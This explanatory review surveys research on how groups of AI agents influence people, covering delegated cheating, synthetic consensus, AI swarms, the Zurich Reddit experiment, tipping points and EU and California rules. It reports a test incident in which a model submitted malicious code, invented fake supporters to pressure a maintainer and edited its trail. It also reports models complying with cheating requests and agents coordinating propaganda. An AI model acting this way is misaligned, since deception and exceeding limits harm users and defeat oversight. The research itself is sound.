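| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, participants had to state outright that a two should become a six, whereas with the dial they could set a preference for profit and leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that this vagueness makes cheating morally easier. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern.

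The figure of 15 percent probably makes people look more dishonest than they are. The dial had seven settings, and anyone who set it even one notch away from full accuracy counted as at least partly cheating. The main findings don't depend on this rule, since they also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

A further experiment tested whether people are more willing to give dishonest tasks to a machine than to another person. The 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. By their own account, about a quarter of these instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ reliably between human and AI agents.

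When instructed to cheat fully, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79 percent of the time, but about half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although they lost money by doing so. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

The models again complied more often than people in a more realistic task, in which participants earned money and then had to declare it for a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross. The models carried out about 60 percent of the requests to declare nothing. In this task, participants did request slightly more underreporting from AI agents, telling them to declare 82.9 percent of the income on average, compared with 85.0 percent for human agents.

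AI delegates can therefore increase cheating, both because some let people request it without asking explicitly and because delegates rarely refuse to cheat. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts that dishonest behaviour will become more common as more people use AI delegates, because developers design AI systems to please the user.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people whose human partner was replaced by a language model were about as considerate when the partner had chosen to delegate the decision as when the model had taken over at random. The title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* indicates that delegating to artificial agents can make people more cooperative in games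 where a group must save together to avert a shared loss.

Köbis and colleagues leave teams of humans and machines to future research, and note that their tasks gave people no opportunity to collude. Delegating to a group of agents might distance a person even further from a dishonest act. If a user gives one agent a sales target and that agent divides the work among four others, the user may never see which of them lied to a customer.

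### Being left out

Agents might also provoke bad behaviour by excluding someone, even if they don't encourage it. Rejection can make people aggressive. In experiments published by Jean Twenge and colleagues in 2001, people who were told that nobody in a group wanted to work with them gave an opponent in a later game louder and longer blasts of noise.

Being excluded by a computer also hurts, and some of Song and colleagues' participants felt left out when several agents disagreed with them. Neither their study nor the Cyberball experiment with computer players measured aggression, so these findings do not show that a group of agents that excludes a user could make that user aggressive.

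Exclusion can also have the opposite effect. In a 2000 study of online exclusion by Kipling Williams and colleagues, people who had been ignored conformed more to a new group afterwards, presumably to regain acceptance. A user whom agents ignore might therefore become more agreeable, which would still be a problem if the agents were urging the user to do something wrong.

### Five agents that ask for a donation

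The most direct evidence that a group of agents can change how people treat others comes from a study that tried to make people more generous. In *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2025) had people discuss donating to the charity Save the Children with five agents that all favoured donating. Participants knew the agents were not real. Before and after the chat, they chose how much of their $5 payment to give away.

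The researchers gave some participants agents designed to resemble them in ethnicity, gender, age and occupation, and gave the others agents with randomly chosen identities that differed from their own. The similar agents should have had more influence, because participants could more easily feel part of their group.

| | Similar agents | Different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average donation before the chat | $0.23 | $0.16 |
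| Average donation after the chat | $1.04 | $0.38 |
| Participants who raised their donation | 8 of 13 | 4 of 16 |
| Average rating of peer pressure | 4.75 | 3.11 |

Donations rose significantly with the similar agents, but the increase with the different ones was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Participants with similar agents also believed more strongly that the group donated and approved of donating. One of them wrote, "I felt if others are doing it, I should do the same."

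These results fit the idea that several agents can make a behaviour look normal, even to people who know the agents are AI. This should work for bad behaviour as well as good, and Feng and colleagues warn that someone could use such a system to reinforce harmful norms or press people into decisions against their own interests. But people may go along more easily with a group that asks for something they already approve of, such as giving to a children's charity. A group that recommended fraud would have to overcome the user's conscience and might cause reactance.

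The experiment is also very small, with 29 people in the final sample. Feng and colleagues report that significantly more people raised their donation with similar agents, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives p = 0.07 for the same counts. The experiment also had no condition with a single agent and no condition without a chat. Some of the increase may therefore have come from the agents' arguments or from being asked for money a second time, and one persuasive agent might have increased donations just as much.

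## Manufactured agreement in online communities

Participants in Feng and colleagues' study knew that the five agents in favour of donating were not people. Someone who reads several comments that agree on a forum usually can't tell whether people wrote them, and whoever controls AI accounts may have good reason to hide that they are AI. Synthetic consensus is the false appearance, created with AI accounts, that many independent people agree.

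*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) makes the best-known argument about the dangers of manufactured agreement. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to the responses they get, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Older bots mostly repeated fixed messages on a schedule, which made them easier to spot.

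Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI agents can shift opinions and norms by faking agreement. Their argument has three premises: agents can keep up distinct personas that pass for people, they can coordinate and adapt without a person directing every post, and people take apparent agreement as a sign of what others think and what is normal. Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, since much depends on how platforms rank, moderate and pay for content. The conclusion also requires enough people to see the posts, and sceptics have their strongest evidence on this point.

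### Undisclosed agents on a Reddit forum

Agents can pass as people for a short time. In Yan and colleagues' ten-minute team chats, participants were barely more likely to suspect an agent of being AI than to suspect a human. An experiment by researchers at the University of Zurich suggests that agents can also pass as people for months, even in a community whose members are used to examining arguments closely.

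Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models on Change My View, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members. People post an opinion there, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The accounts did not disclose that AI wrote the comments, which broke the forum's rules. Some accounts posed as people with relevant life histories, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

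The experiment compared three kinds of AI comment. Generic comments responded only to the post. For personalised comments, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. According to the researchers' draft, personalised comments earned deltas 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and those from the trained model 9 percent, compared with about 3 percent for human comments. The researchers also reported that no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments, although Reddit's systems caught some of the accounts.

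The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and announced legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results.

The claim that the agents were three to six times as persuasive as humans is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human commenters and the human average includes comments written with little effort. Users also award deltas publicly, so a delta may reflect politeness as well as a change of belief. Personalised comments did not do meaningfully better than generic ones, which gives little support to the fear that agents will persuade people by profiling them.

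The experiment is good evidence that AI accounts can pass as people and win arguments. It provides little evidence about synthetic consensus, because it tested how well individual comments persuaded people and did not surround anyone with a false majority. The accounts were also not autonomous, since the researchers said they had checked every comment before posting it.

### Agents that coordinate

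Simulations show that agents can coordinate with little direction. Older influence operations used tactics such as flooding a hashtag to create an illusion of wide agreement (Orlando et al., 2026). Orlando and colleagues studied whether agents on a simulated version of X would start to support one another in similar ways.

*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten agents had to promote a fictitious candidate and a hashtag to 40 agents that played ordinary users. In one condition, the ten knew only the campaign's goal. In another, they also knew who their teammates were. In a third, they held regular strategy sessions and voted on a plan.

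Agents that knew who their teammates were coordinated nearly as much as agents that planned together. The agents shared one another's posts, settled on the same talking points and reused whatever had been popular. One agent justified sharing a post by saying that several teammates had already responded to it. The results were similar with 500 agents.

This is decent evidence that an operator would not have to write a detailed script. But the ordinary users were also programs, and simulated users often fail to predict how real ones behave, so the result is no evidence about the effect on people.

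Dolan describes agents' tendency to adopt the majority opinion unprompted. This could also work against a swarm's operator, because the agents could drift from their intended message if they follow one another or the people they are supposed to influence. Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents that adapt locally and check in with a central program from time to time, which might prevent this drift.

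### A model that invented supporters

In a July 2026 test, an AI model invented people to create pressure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well seven models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had deliberately given the models access to the open internet and switched off some of the developers' safety filters.

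In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project. It then created several fake identities to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

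Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, or specifically told it not to. It seems to have come up with fake supporters as a way to complete its task. Elsewhere in the incident, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

Such behaviour was rare even under these conditions. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and agents went beyond the limits of the test in 10 runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The configurations it tested are not on sale to the public.

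In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation to examine whether the model thought its targets were fictional people. The model often did reason that they were simulated, but its grounds for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. In its own summary of this work, AISI (2026) treats the incident partly as a failure of alignment, meaning that the model did not reliably act as intended or respect its limits.

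The case shows that a current model can manufacture a small consensus on its own initiative. The one person it targeted did not give in, so the case doesn't show that the tactic works. But a maintainer has a duty to look at the code itself, while someone scrolling through comments may have little to go on except other people's reactions.

### What readers make of apparent agreement

People respond to signs of agreement from strangers they never meet, as the signatures on Latane and Wolf's campus questionnaire showed. A 2013 experiment by Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor found a similar effect online. They gave randomly chosen comments on a news site one fake upvote each. Those comments ended up with ratings 25 percent higher on average than comments that received no fake vote. Fake downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them.

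That experiment is probably the best evidence for this part of the argument, because it took place on a real site and assigned the fake votes at random. But it measured ratings of comments, and someone can upvote a comment without changing their mind about its subject. Cabrera, Ross and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of community structure on opinion expression*, cite research finding that what people see on social media only slightly affects their estimate of public opinion.

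Schroeder and colleagues write that citizens update their opinions based more on peer norms than on evidence. In research on group polarization, however, arguments tended to matter more than social comparison. A swarm of AI agents can supply both, and its arguments may influence people more than its size.

A swarm could be better than a group chat at faking independence. Song and colleagues suspected that people discount agreement among agents because they assume the agents share the same data. A reader who sees what looks like a retired farmer, a student and a nurse reach the same conclusion in three different forums has no obvious reason to discount their agreement. Schroeder and colleagues worry especially about a false consensus that seems to include both political sides. Real agreement between people who usually disagree is unusually good evidence, so faking it should be unusually misleading.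 Nobody appears to have tested this with AI accounts.

### How a few accounts could silence one side

Fake agreement might change a debate even if it persuades nobody. According to the political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence, people fear isolation and so keep quiet when they sense that most others disagree with them. Their silence makes their side look smaller, which leads more of its supporters to keep quiet. As a result, there can appear to be a consensus around a view that most people do not share.

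Suppose ten people are discussing a proposal online, five on each side. Two bots join one side, making it seven against five. Someone on the smaller side feels outnumbered and stops posting. Others who used to read that person's posts now see one fewer supporter, and some of them stop too, while the bots keep posting.

Ross, Pilz and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, modelled the theory in a simulated social network. It had 1,000 virtual participants, half on each side of an issue, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). Without bots, each side dominated in half of the runs. When bots made up as few as 20 to 40 accounts, or 2 to 4 percent of the network, the side they supported won about two-thirds of the time. The effect depended on how densely connected the network was and where the bots were in it.

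The bots' side won in "two out of three cases", but it would have won half of the runs without them, so the bots changed the outcome in roughly one run in six. News reports and later papers often quote the first figure on its own. The effect is still large for so few accounts, but it depends on the even split at the start, because the outcome of an almost balanced debate is the easiest to change.

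Cabrera and colleagues used the same rules for individual behaviour but divided the network into communities whose members mostly talk among themselves. When the network had many small communities, one side was less likely to fall silent everywhere, because some communities remained safe places for its opinion. More links between communities made it more likely that one side would fall silent everywhere. This suggests that separate online communities, which people often blame for polarization, may also offer some protection against a false consensus. A swarm that joined many communities at once might get around that protection, but the model did not include a swarm.

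In these models, the opinions people express change. Someone who stops posting may hold the same beliefs as before, so the result is closer to compliance than to conversion. The change could still matter politically, because journalists and politicians see only what people say.

### How a minority can overturn a convention

Norms can also change because enough people behave differently. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how many people this takes. They used a human version of the naming game that Flint Ashery and colleagues later ran with AI agents. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs tried to give a pictured face the same name, winning money if they succeeded and losing some if they failed.

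Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the five groups where they made up 25 to 31 percent, between 72 and 100 percent were. In one case, a single extra confederate was enough for the new name to take over.

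The sudden change follows from how people learn. In Centola and colleagues' model, each person uses whichever name would have paid best in their recent encounters. With a memory of 12 encounters, which fits what the participants did, someone switches for certain once at least seven of the last 12 partners have used the new name. If 15 percent of partners are confederates and everyone else sticks to the old name, the probability of this is

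P(at least 7 of 12) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.15^k × 0.85^(12−k), for k from 7 to 12

This comes to about 1 in 1,500. With 25 percent confederates, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, which makes the next switch more likely. Below the tipping point, which is about 24 percent in a large population, too few people switch, and they soon return to the old name. Above it, people keep switching until the whole group uses the new name.

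A quarter is far more than the 2 to 4 percent in Ross and colleagues' model because the confederates had a harder task. They had to overturn a convention that everyone else was paid to follow, while the bots in the model only had to tip an evenly split debate. Whether either share is realistic for an online community depends on the community's size. Four fake accounts would make up a quarter of a discussion with 16 participants, but a quarter of Change My View's membership would be nearly a million accounts.

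Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent tipping point is not universal. Their participants had no reason to care which name won, whereas people have feelings about abortion or what counts as polite. The model predicts that a moderate preference for the old convention would raise the tipping point only slightly, but this applies to people who would still switch for a better payoff, and someone who regards a norm as a moral matter may not.

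Some members of online communities may themselves be agents, since people have begun to let AI agents search, shop and post for them. These agents could spread a fake trend further. Researchers found that AI agents needed less social reinforcement than human subjects before supporting a new policy or adopting a new technology. As a result, behaviours spread more widely in networks of humans and agents when more of the members were agents.

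The effect of group size is less clear. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026) reports that when every agent can see all the others, agents follow a given majority less strongly as the group grows. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found no such weakening. The first paper also stresses that the structure of the network matters, because it determines what each agent sees. An agent with four contacts can find that most of them hold a view that is rare in the rest of the network.

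### Doubts about reach and effect

Real influence operations have often had much less effect than one would expect from these models. The best-known example, which Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite, is the set of Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran before the 2016 American election. A 2023 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues found that 1 percent of users accounted for 70 percent of exposure to these accounts. Those users were mostly strong Republicans, so much of the material reached people who already leaned toward the views it promoted. The study detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

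Other research on bots also gives reason to doubt their influence. A comparison of the 2016 American and 2017 German election campaigns found that orchestrated accounts on Twitter amplified candidates' messages but mostly failed to bring them to new audiences. The University of Edinburgh's *Bots less bother on Twitter than celebs, study finds* reports that bots' posts on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and climate had far less impact on users' views than posts by famous people and influencers. The most influential accounts had more than 10,000 followers, which a new fake account does not have.

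Even the number of bots is uncertain. Tagesspiegel Background's *The Social Bot Fairy Tale* criticises a study of German politics that relied on Botometer, a program that estimates whether an account is automated. The article looked at four accounts and found that German companies ran all of them, none had anything to do with politics and none seemed automated. If detectors often mistake people for bots, studies that use them may overestimate how common bots are. These studies may also misjudge the bots' influence, because they are partly measuring the influence of people.

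Bots may still affect some people. Vedres (2024) found that the effect of direct contact with bots on X on people's sentiment about climate change depended on how much they had supported the climate movement beforehand. Opposite reactions in different groups could cancel out in an average.

Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation relied on people, which limited how much it could post and how fast it could learn from failure, and that AI removes these limits. They add that the operation also aimed to sow distrust, so persuasion was not the only measure of success. The first reply is only partly convincing. AI makes good posts cheaper to produce, but the Russian operation's main problem was reaching people who did not already agree. AI accounts with no followers would have the same problem, however well they wrote.

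Agents that join conversations may not need followers to reach people. The Zurich researchers' accounts didn't, because they replied to people who had asked for counter-arguments. A swarm could also try to win followers first. In a 2024 simulation by Bao Tran Truong and colleagues, getting real users to follow fake accounts was the tactic most likely to make low-quality content go viral, while concentrating on influential users was less effective. Evidence from broadcasts on Twitter in 2016 may therefore understate how much influence conversational agents can have, but that influence could still be small.

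False agreement can also reach people who never see the posts. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, consider this in Africa, where an estimated 36 percent of people used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent worldwide. The people online include many of the journalists, politicians and religious leaders who shape debate offline. They could mistake a synthetic consensus for national opinion and repeat it on the radio, where listeners would have no sign that it came from fake accounts. But people offline also get news from trusted local sources, which limits a swarm's influence on them.

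Fake accounts could do harm even if they convince no one. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues describe swarms that harass a journalist or politician until the target withdraws from public life. They also expect that people who know such swarms exist will begin to doubt real agreement and accuse real people of being bots. An operator who wanted to spread confusion might therefore welcome being exposed.

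According to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, there was no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. Small models that run on ordinary hardware can already make it faster and cheaper to produce political posts in a persona's voice, but their use in coordinated campaigns remains untested. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations to come first, with people supplying local knowledge, credible accounts and strategy while AI supplies volume, translation and variety. They cite one state-backed campaign that has already moved in this direction. It published more articles after adopting AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility.

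## What can reduce the harm

Hidden swarms and openly artificial groups need different remedies. A swarm loses much of its advantage if readers learn that its accounts are AI, because the accounts no longer look like independent people. Agents in companion apps and advice tools are usually labelled as AI already, and they can still sway users. Remedies for these groups have to address other sources of influence, such as the pressure of a unanimous group or the agents' tendency to echo the user. Researchers have tested few of these remedies directly, so most of the evidence comes from experiments with other aims.

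### A dissenting agent

A single ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments, so a dissenting agent is an obvious remedy to try. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend that systems highlight minority views to make users reflect, but their own results for panels of five are less encouraging. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's. Each cell gives the figure for unanimous panels, then for panels with one dissenter.

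| Task | Kept a right answer | Switched to a right answer | Ended up right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20% → 51% | 99% → 80% | 56% → 75% |
| Reoffending | 58% → 50% | 68% → 35% | 67% → 37% |
| Dating | 44% → 62% | 63% → 43% | 62% → 49% |

When the panel included a dissenter, people kept more of their correct answers in two of the three tasks but switched to correct answers less often in all three. Only two differences were statistically reliable, both in the reoffending task, where people switched to correct answers less often and ended up correct less often. The dissenter may not have caused these differences, since advisers tend to disagree on harder cases.

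Dissent had a clearer effect on confidence. In all three tasks, participants with panels of three advisers became more confident when the advisers agreed and slightly less confident when they did not. This drop in confidence is useful if the advice might be wrong.

The dissent in this study was genuine, because the advisers had reached different predictions. A developer can also stage dissent by instructing an agent to disagree. Suppose two independent advisers, each right 70 percent of the time, give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The probability that they are right is 84 percent. If a third independent adviser of the same quality disagrees, it falls to 70 percent. If the third adviser has been told to disagree whatever the others say, the user's estimate should stay at 84 percent, but a user who thinks the dissent is genuine will still lower it to 70. Staged dissent therefore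 protects people from bad advice only by making good advice less convincing too.

Dissent can also make a group more persuasive. Lee and Lee's participants trusted groups with one dissenter more than groups that opposed them unanimously, and their confidence rose when dissent spread among the agents on a schedule. In their shorter paper, Lee and Lee warn that a system could strengthen a user's belief by bringing in an extreme opponent to attack it and provoke reactance. To the user, this would look like a balanced debate. It would be safer to show only disagreement that already exists, and to tell users when a developer has assigned the sides.

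### Fewer agents and less emphasis on agreement

Tsuchiya and Baba also advise developers to limit a panel to the number of opinions a user can compare. Three advisers improved accuracy in two of their tasks and five did not, so small panels seem to lose little accuracy. But small panels help with confusion more than with conformity, because three disagreeing agents were enough to move opinions in Song and colleagues' experiment, and Asch thought that about three people were enough to create a consensus.

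Small panels may leave people feeling less in control. In the income task, participants rated how much they had made the decision on their own initiative. The average rating was 3.14 out of 6 with three advisers, compared with 3.87 with one and 4.21 with five. But this was the only reliable difference in 30 such comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

A system could also stop pointing out when agents agree, which the host did in Song and colleagues' experiment. Lee and Lee suggest delaying such signals when a user's confidence is rising quickly. Nobody seems to have compared the same group chat with and without them. The closest evidence is Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, in which hiding the separate verdicts helped people reject wrong advice but also made them less likely to follow right advice. Hiding agreement therefore makes most sense when the agreement is weak evidence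 that the advice is right, as when one model writes all five characters.

### Telling users that agents share a model

Agreement among copies of one model is mostly repetition, but users can take this into account only if they know about it. Lee and Lee propose, but did not test, interfaces that show whether agents share tools, memory or sources and when they recycle the same evidence. If Song and colleagues are right that people already assume agents draw on the same data, such a notice would add little.

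People may also fail to use the information. In a 2019 study of human sources by Sami Yousif and colleagues, readers found a claim about as convincing when several articles relied on one original source as when each article had its own.

A notice saying that the agents run on different models could mislead users into thinking the agents' opinions are independent. Hossain and colleagues found that three leading models from different companies provided only about as much evidence as 1.4 independent opinions. Giving users a figure like this would be more informative, but it varies by task, and few users would know how to use it.

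Developers can also make agents more independent. Lee and Lee suggest a "firewall" that stops agents from changing their views just because other agents disagree, and requires outside evidence instead. Batra and colleagues' results support this, since their agents remained much more independent when they could not read one another's answers. However, making agents independent does not address a user's wish to fit in, because a user can feel left out by five agents even while knowing exactly how they work.

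### Asking first and flattering less

The students in Deutsch and Gerard's experiment conformed far less if they had written down their own judgment before hearing anyone else's. An AI tool can easily ask for the user's view first. In a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people made decisions about the nutritional content of meals with advice from an AI. Some used designs that forced them to think, including one that withheld the advice until they had made their own choice. These designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people most disliked the designs that worked best.

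Asking people for their own answer before showing them advice is not enough by itself. All of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants answered first, and most of those who had been right still gave up their answer when three advisers were unanimously wrong. Answering first may have helped somewhat, but the study had no condition without it for comparison.

Developers can reduce sycophancy by changing how they train chatbots. Training relies partly on people's ratings of chatbots' answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and said giving weight to users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed to the problem. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reduced sycophancy by training models on simple artificial examples in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. They measured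 the models' answers, not the effect on users, but Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that users would benefit, because their standard chatbot brought people's choices closer together than a more sycophantic version did.

Training a model not to flatter users has less effect on agents with assigned opinions. If a developer writes five characters who share the user's politics, the characters will agree with the user even if the underlying model doesn't tend to flatter.

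### The European Union's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, including harmful manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban on manipulation applies only if four conditions hold together:

- Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
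- These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Labelling its agents as AI does not exempt an operator from this ban. The European Commission interprets the ban as covering techniques that people notice but cannot resist, and manipulation that a system has learned without anyone intending it. Manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, and the tendency to follow a unanimous group is arguably one.

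Article 5 is unlikely to cover most of the opinion shifts that researchers have measured. If five openly artificial "investors" persuaded someone to put their savings into a worthless scheme, that could meet all four conditions. Five agents that make a user slightly more hostile to immigration probably would not, because it would be hard to point to a decision or to significant harm. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly.

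Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that put AI systems on the market to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a law that took effect in late July 2026, postponed other parts of the AI Act and introduced new prohibited practices, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. It barely changed Article 50 and did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking with AI. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* (2026) lists a single extension, which gave providers of generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the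 systems' output.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend this duty to agents that work together. Each agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but companion apps are likely to need periodic reminders. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) left their formal adoption until all the translations were ready.

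An openly artificial group can meet these requirements and keep most of its influence. Five clearly labelled AI agents comply even if they share a model and a developer gave them all the same opinion. Disclosing whom they act for might help a little, because users could see that five agents naming the same company are not independent. But the European Commission's examples are agents that make bookings or negotiate contracts, and it is unclear what the characters in a group chat would have to disclose. Users also can't tell from a label whether the agents agreed only after reading one another's answers.

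Article 50 does more about hidden accounts, because it covers AI bots on social networks, but not everyone involved has to comply. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are exempt from the labelling duties that apply to organisations, although the provider must still build disclosure into the system. Platforms that only carry other people's content have no labelling duty under the AI Act. Systems developed solely for scientific research are also exempt, so Article 50 might not prevent another experiment like the one on Change My View, though research ethics rules would still apply.

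### California's bot and companion laws

California's 2018 bot law, Senate Bill 1001, prohibits using a bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. Operators who clearly disclose the bot are not liable, so the law does not restrict groups of bots that are openly artificial. It may also not cover a hidden group of bots that tries to change opinions without targeting a sale or an election.

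Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and maintain a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

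The law also requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide. This could protect even users who know they are talking with AI, and it would presumably also apply to a group of companions. But neither law deals with the pressure that several agents create by agreeing. A rule that did might require operators to tell users when the operators have chosen the agents' positions.

### Limits, detection and proof that users are people

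A platform could try to stop hidden swarms by limiting how many accounts each operator may run. To enforce the limit, it would have to know which accounts have the same operator. In their *Science* article, Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter networks of bots, but they do not propose a limit on accounts.

Charging a monthly fee for each account would protect large communities better than small ones. In Ross and colleagues' simulation, 40 accounts were enough to tip an evenly split debate among 1,000 participants. At $1 per account, they would cost $40 a month. At the same rate, fake accounts equal to a quarter of Change My View's membership would cost nearly $1 million a month.

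Platforms can also look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence, which has the advantage that nobody has to decide which posts are true. Schroeder and colleagues recommend doing this constantly, with public audits. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and aim to make attacks harder rather than impossible. Agents can vary their wording and timing, and a swarm could learn to imitate a real grassroots campaign, whose supporters also post similar things at the same time.

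False alarms are a serious problem when bots are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 accounts are bots, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but also wrongly flags 2 percent of humans. It will flag about 28 bots and 19 humans, so about two in five flagged accounts will belong to real people. If the platform deletes every flagged account, it will silence those people.

Schroeder and colleagues describe a milder option, an "AI shield" that labels suspicious posts and lets each user decide whether to hide them. Swarms could abuse this too, by falsely reporting their opponents. Platforms may also be reluctant to look for fake accounts, since these inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers.

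Requiring users to prove that they are human would make large swarms harder to build, but it could also harm legitimate users. Millions of people online have no official identification, and biometric checks such as face scans put privacy at risk. Real-name rules could expose dissidents and whistleblowers who need anonymity to speak safely. Schroeder and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms verify people but let them post anonymously, and repeat the check from time to time in case someone has hijacked the account. Even then, a verified person could let an AI write every post, sometimes for good reasons such as writing in a second language.

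None of these measures affects an app in which the company openly runs all the agents.

### Useful influence and vulnerable users

Strict rules against agents agreeing could also prevent some benefits. People often join groups because they want to be influenced. A 2020 Cochrane review found that Alcoholics Anonymous and similar programmes helped more people stay continuously abstinent than other established treatments. Groups of agents might offer some of the same support to people who cannot find or face a human group, though this is untested.

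A student with a wrong answer may be more willing to reconsider if several agents agree on the right one, as Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were. Because agreement among agents may help people as well as harm them, it matters who chose the agents' goal. A smoker might set up five agents to help them quit, while a customer's five "fellow shoppers" might work for the seller.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The European Commission also expects clearer notices and more reminders for children, elderly people, people with disabilities and those with lower literacy. There is only weak evidence for the broader claim that younger and less educated users need more protection because agents sway them more easily.

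The best evidence on age comes from Vollmer and colleagues' experiments, in which children conformed to robots and adults did not, but the robots were physically in the room rather than agents in a chat. Younger adults seemed somewhat easier to sway in Song and colleagues' study, but only on some measures and in groups of about 30 people. The teenagers in Di Dio and colleagues' experiment took no more risks when an avatar encouraged them to.

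There is even less evidence on education. None of the main experiments with groups of agents set out to compare people by schooling. Lee and Lee measured a loosely related trait, how much people enjoy effortful thinking. People who enjoyed it more gained less confidence during the chats, but neither this trait nor a questionnaire on susceptibility to other people's influence predicted how far opinions moved. People who were more open to AI reported both going along with the agents more and really changing their minds more.

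Remedies may also work less well for some of the people who need them. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, the designs that made people think first were more helpful to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Children may deserve extra protection even if they are no easier to persuade, because the same influence could do them more harm. A notice that a child can understand imposes little burden and is justified without further evidence. Age checks are harder to justify because adults would also have to prove their age, which poses much the same risks to privacy and anonymous speech as proving they are human.
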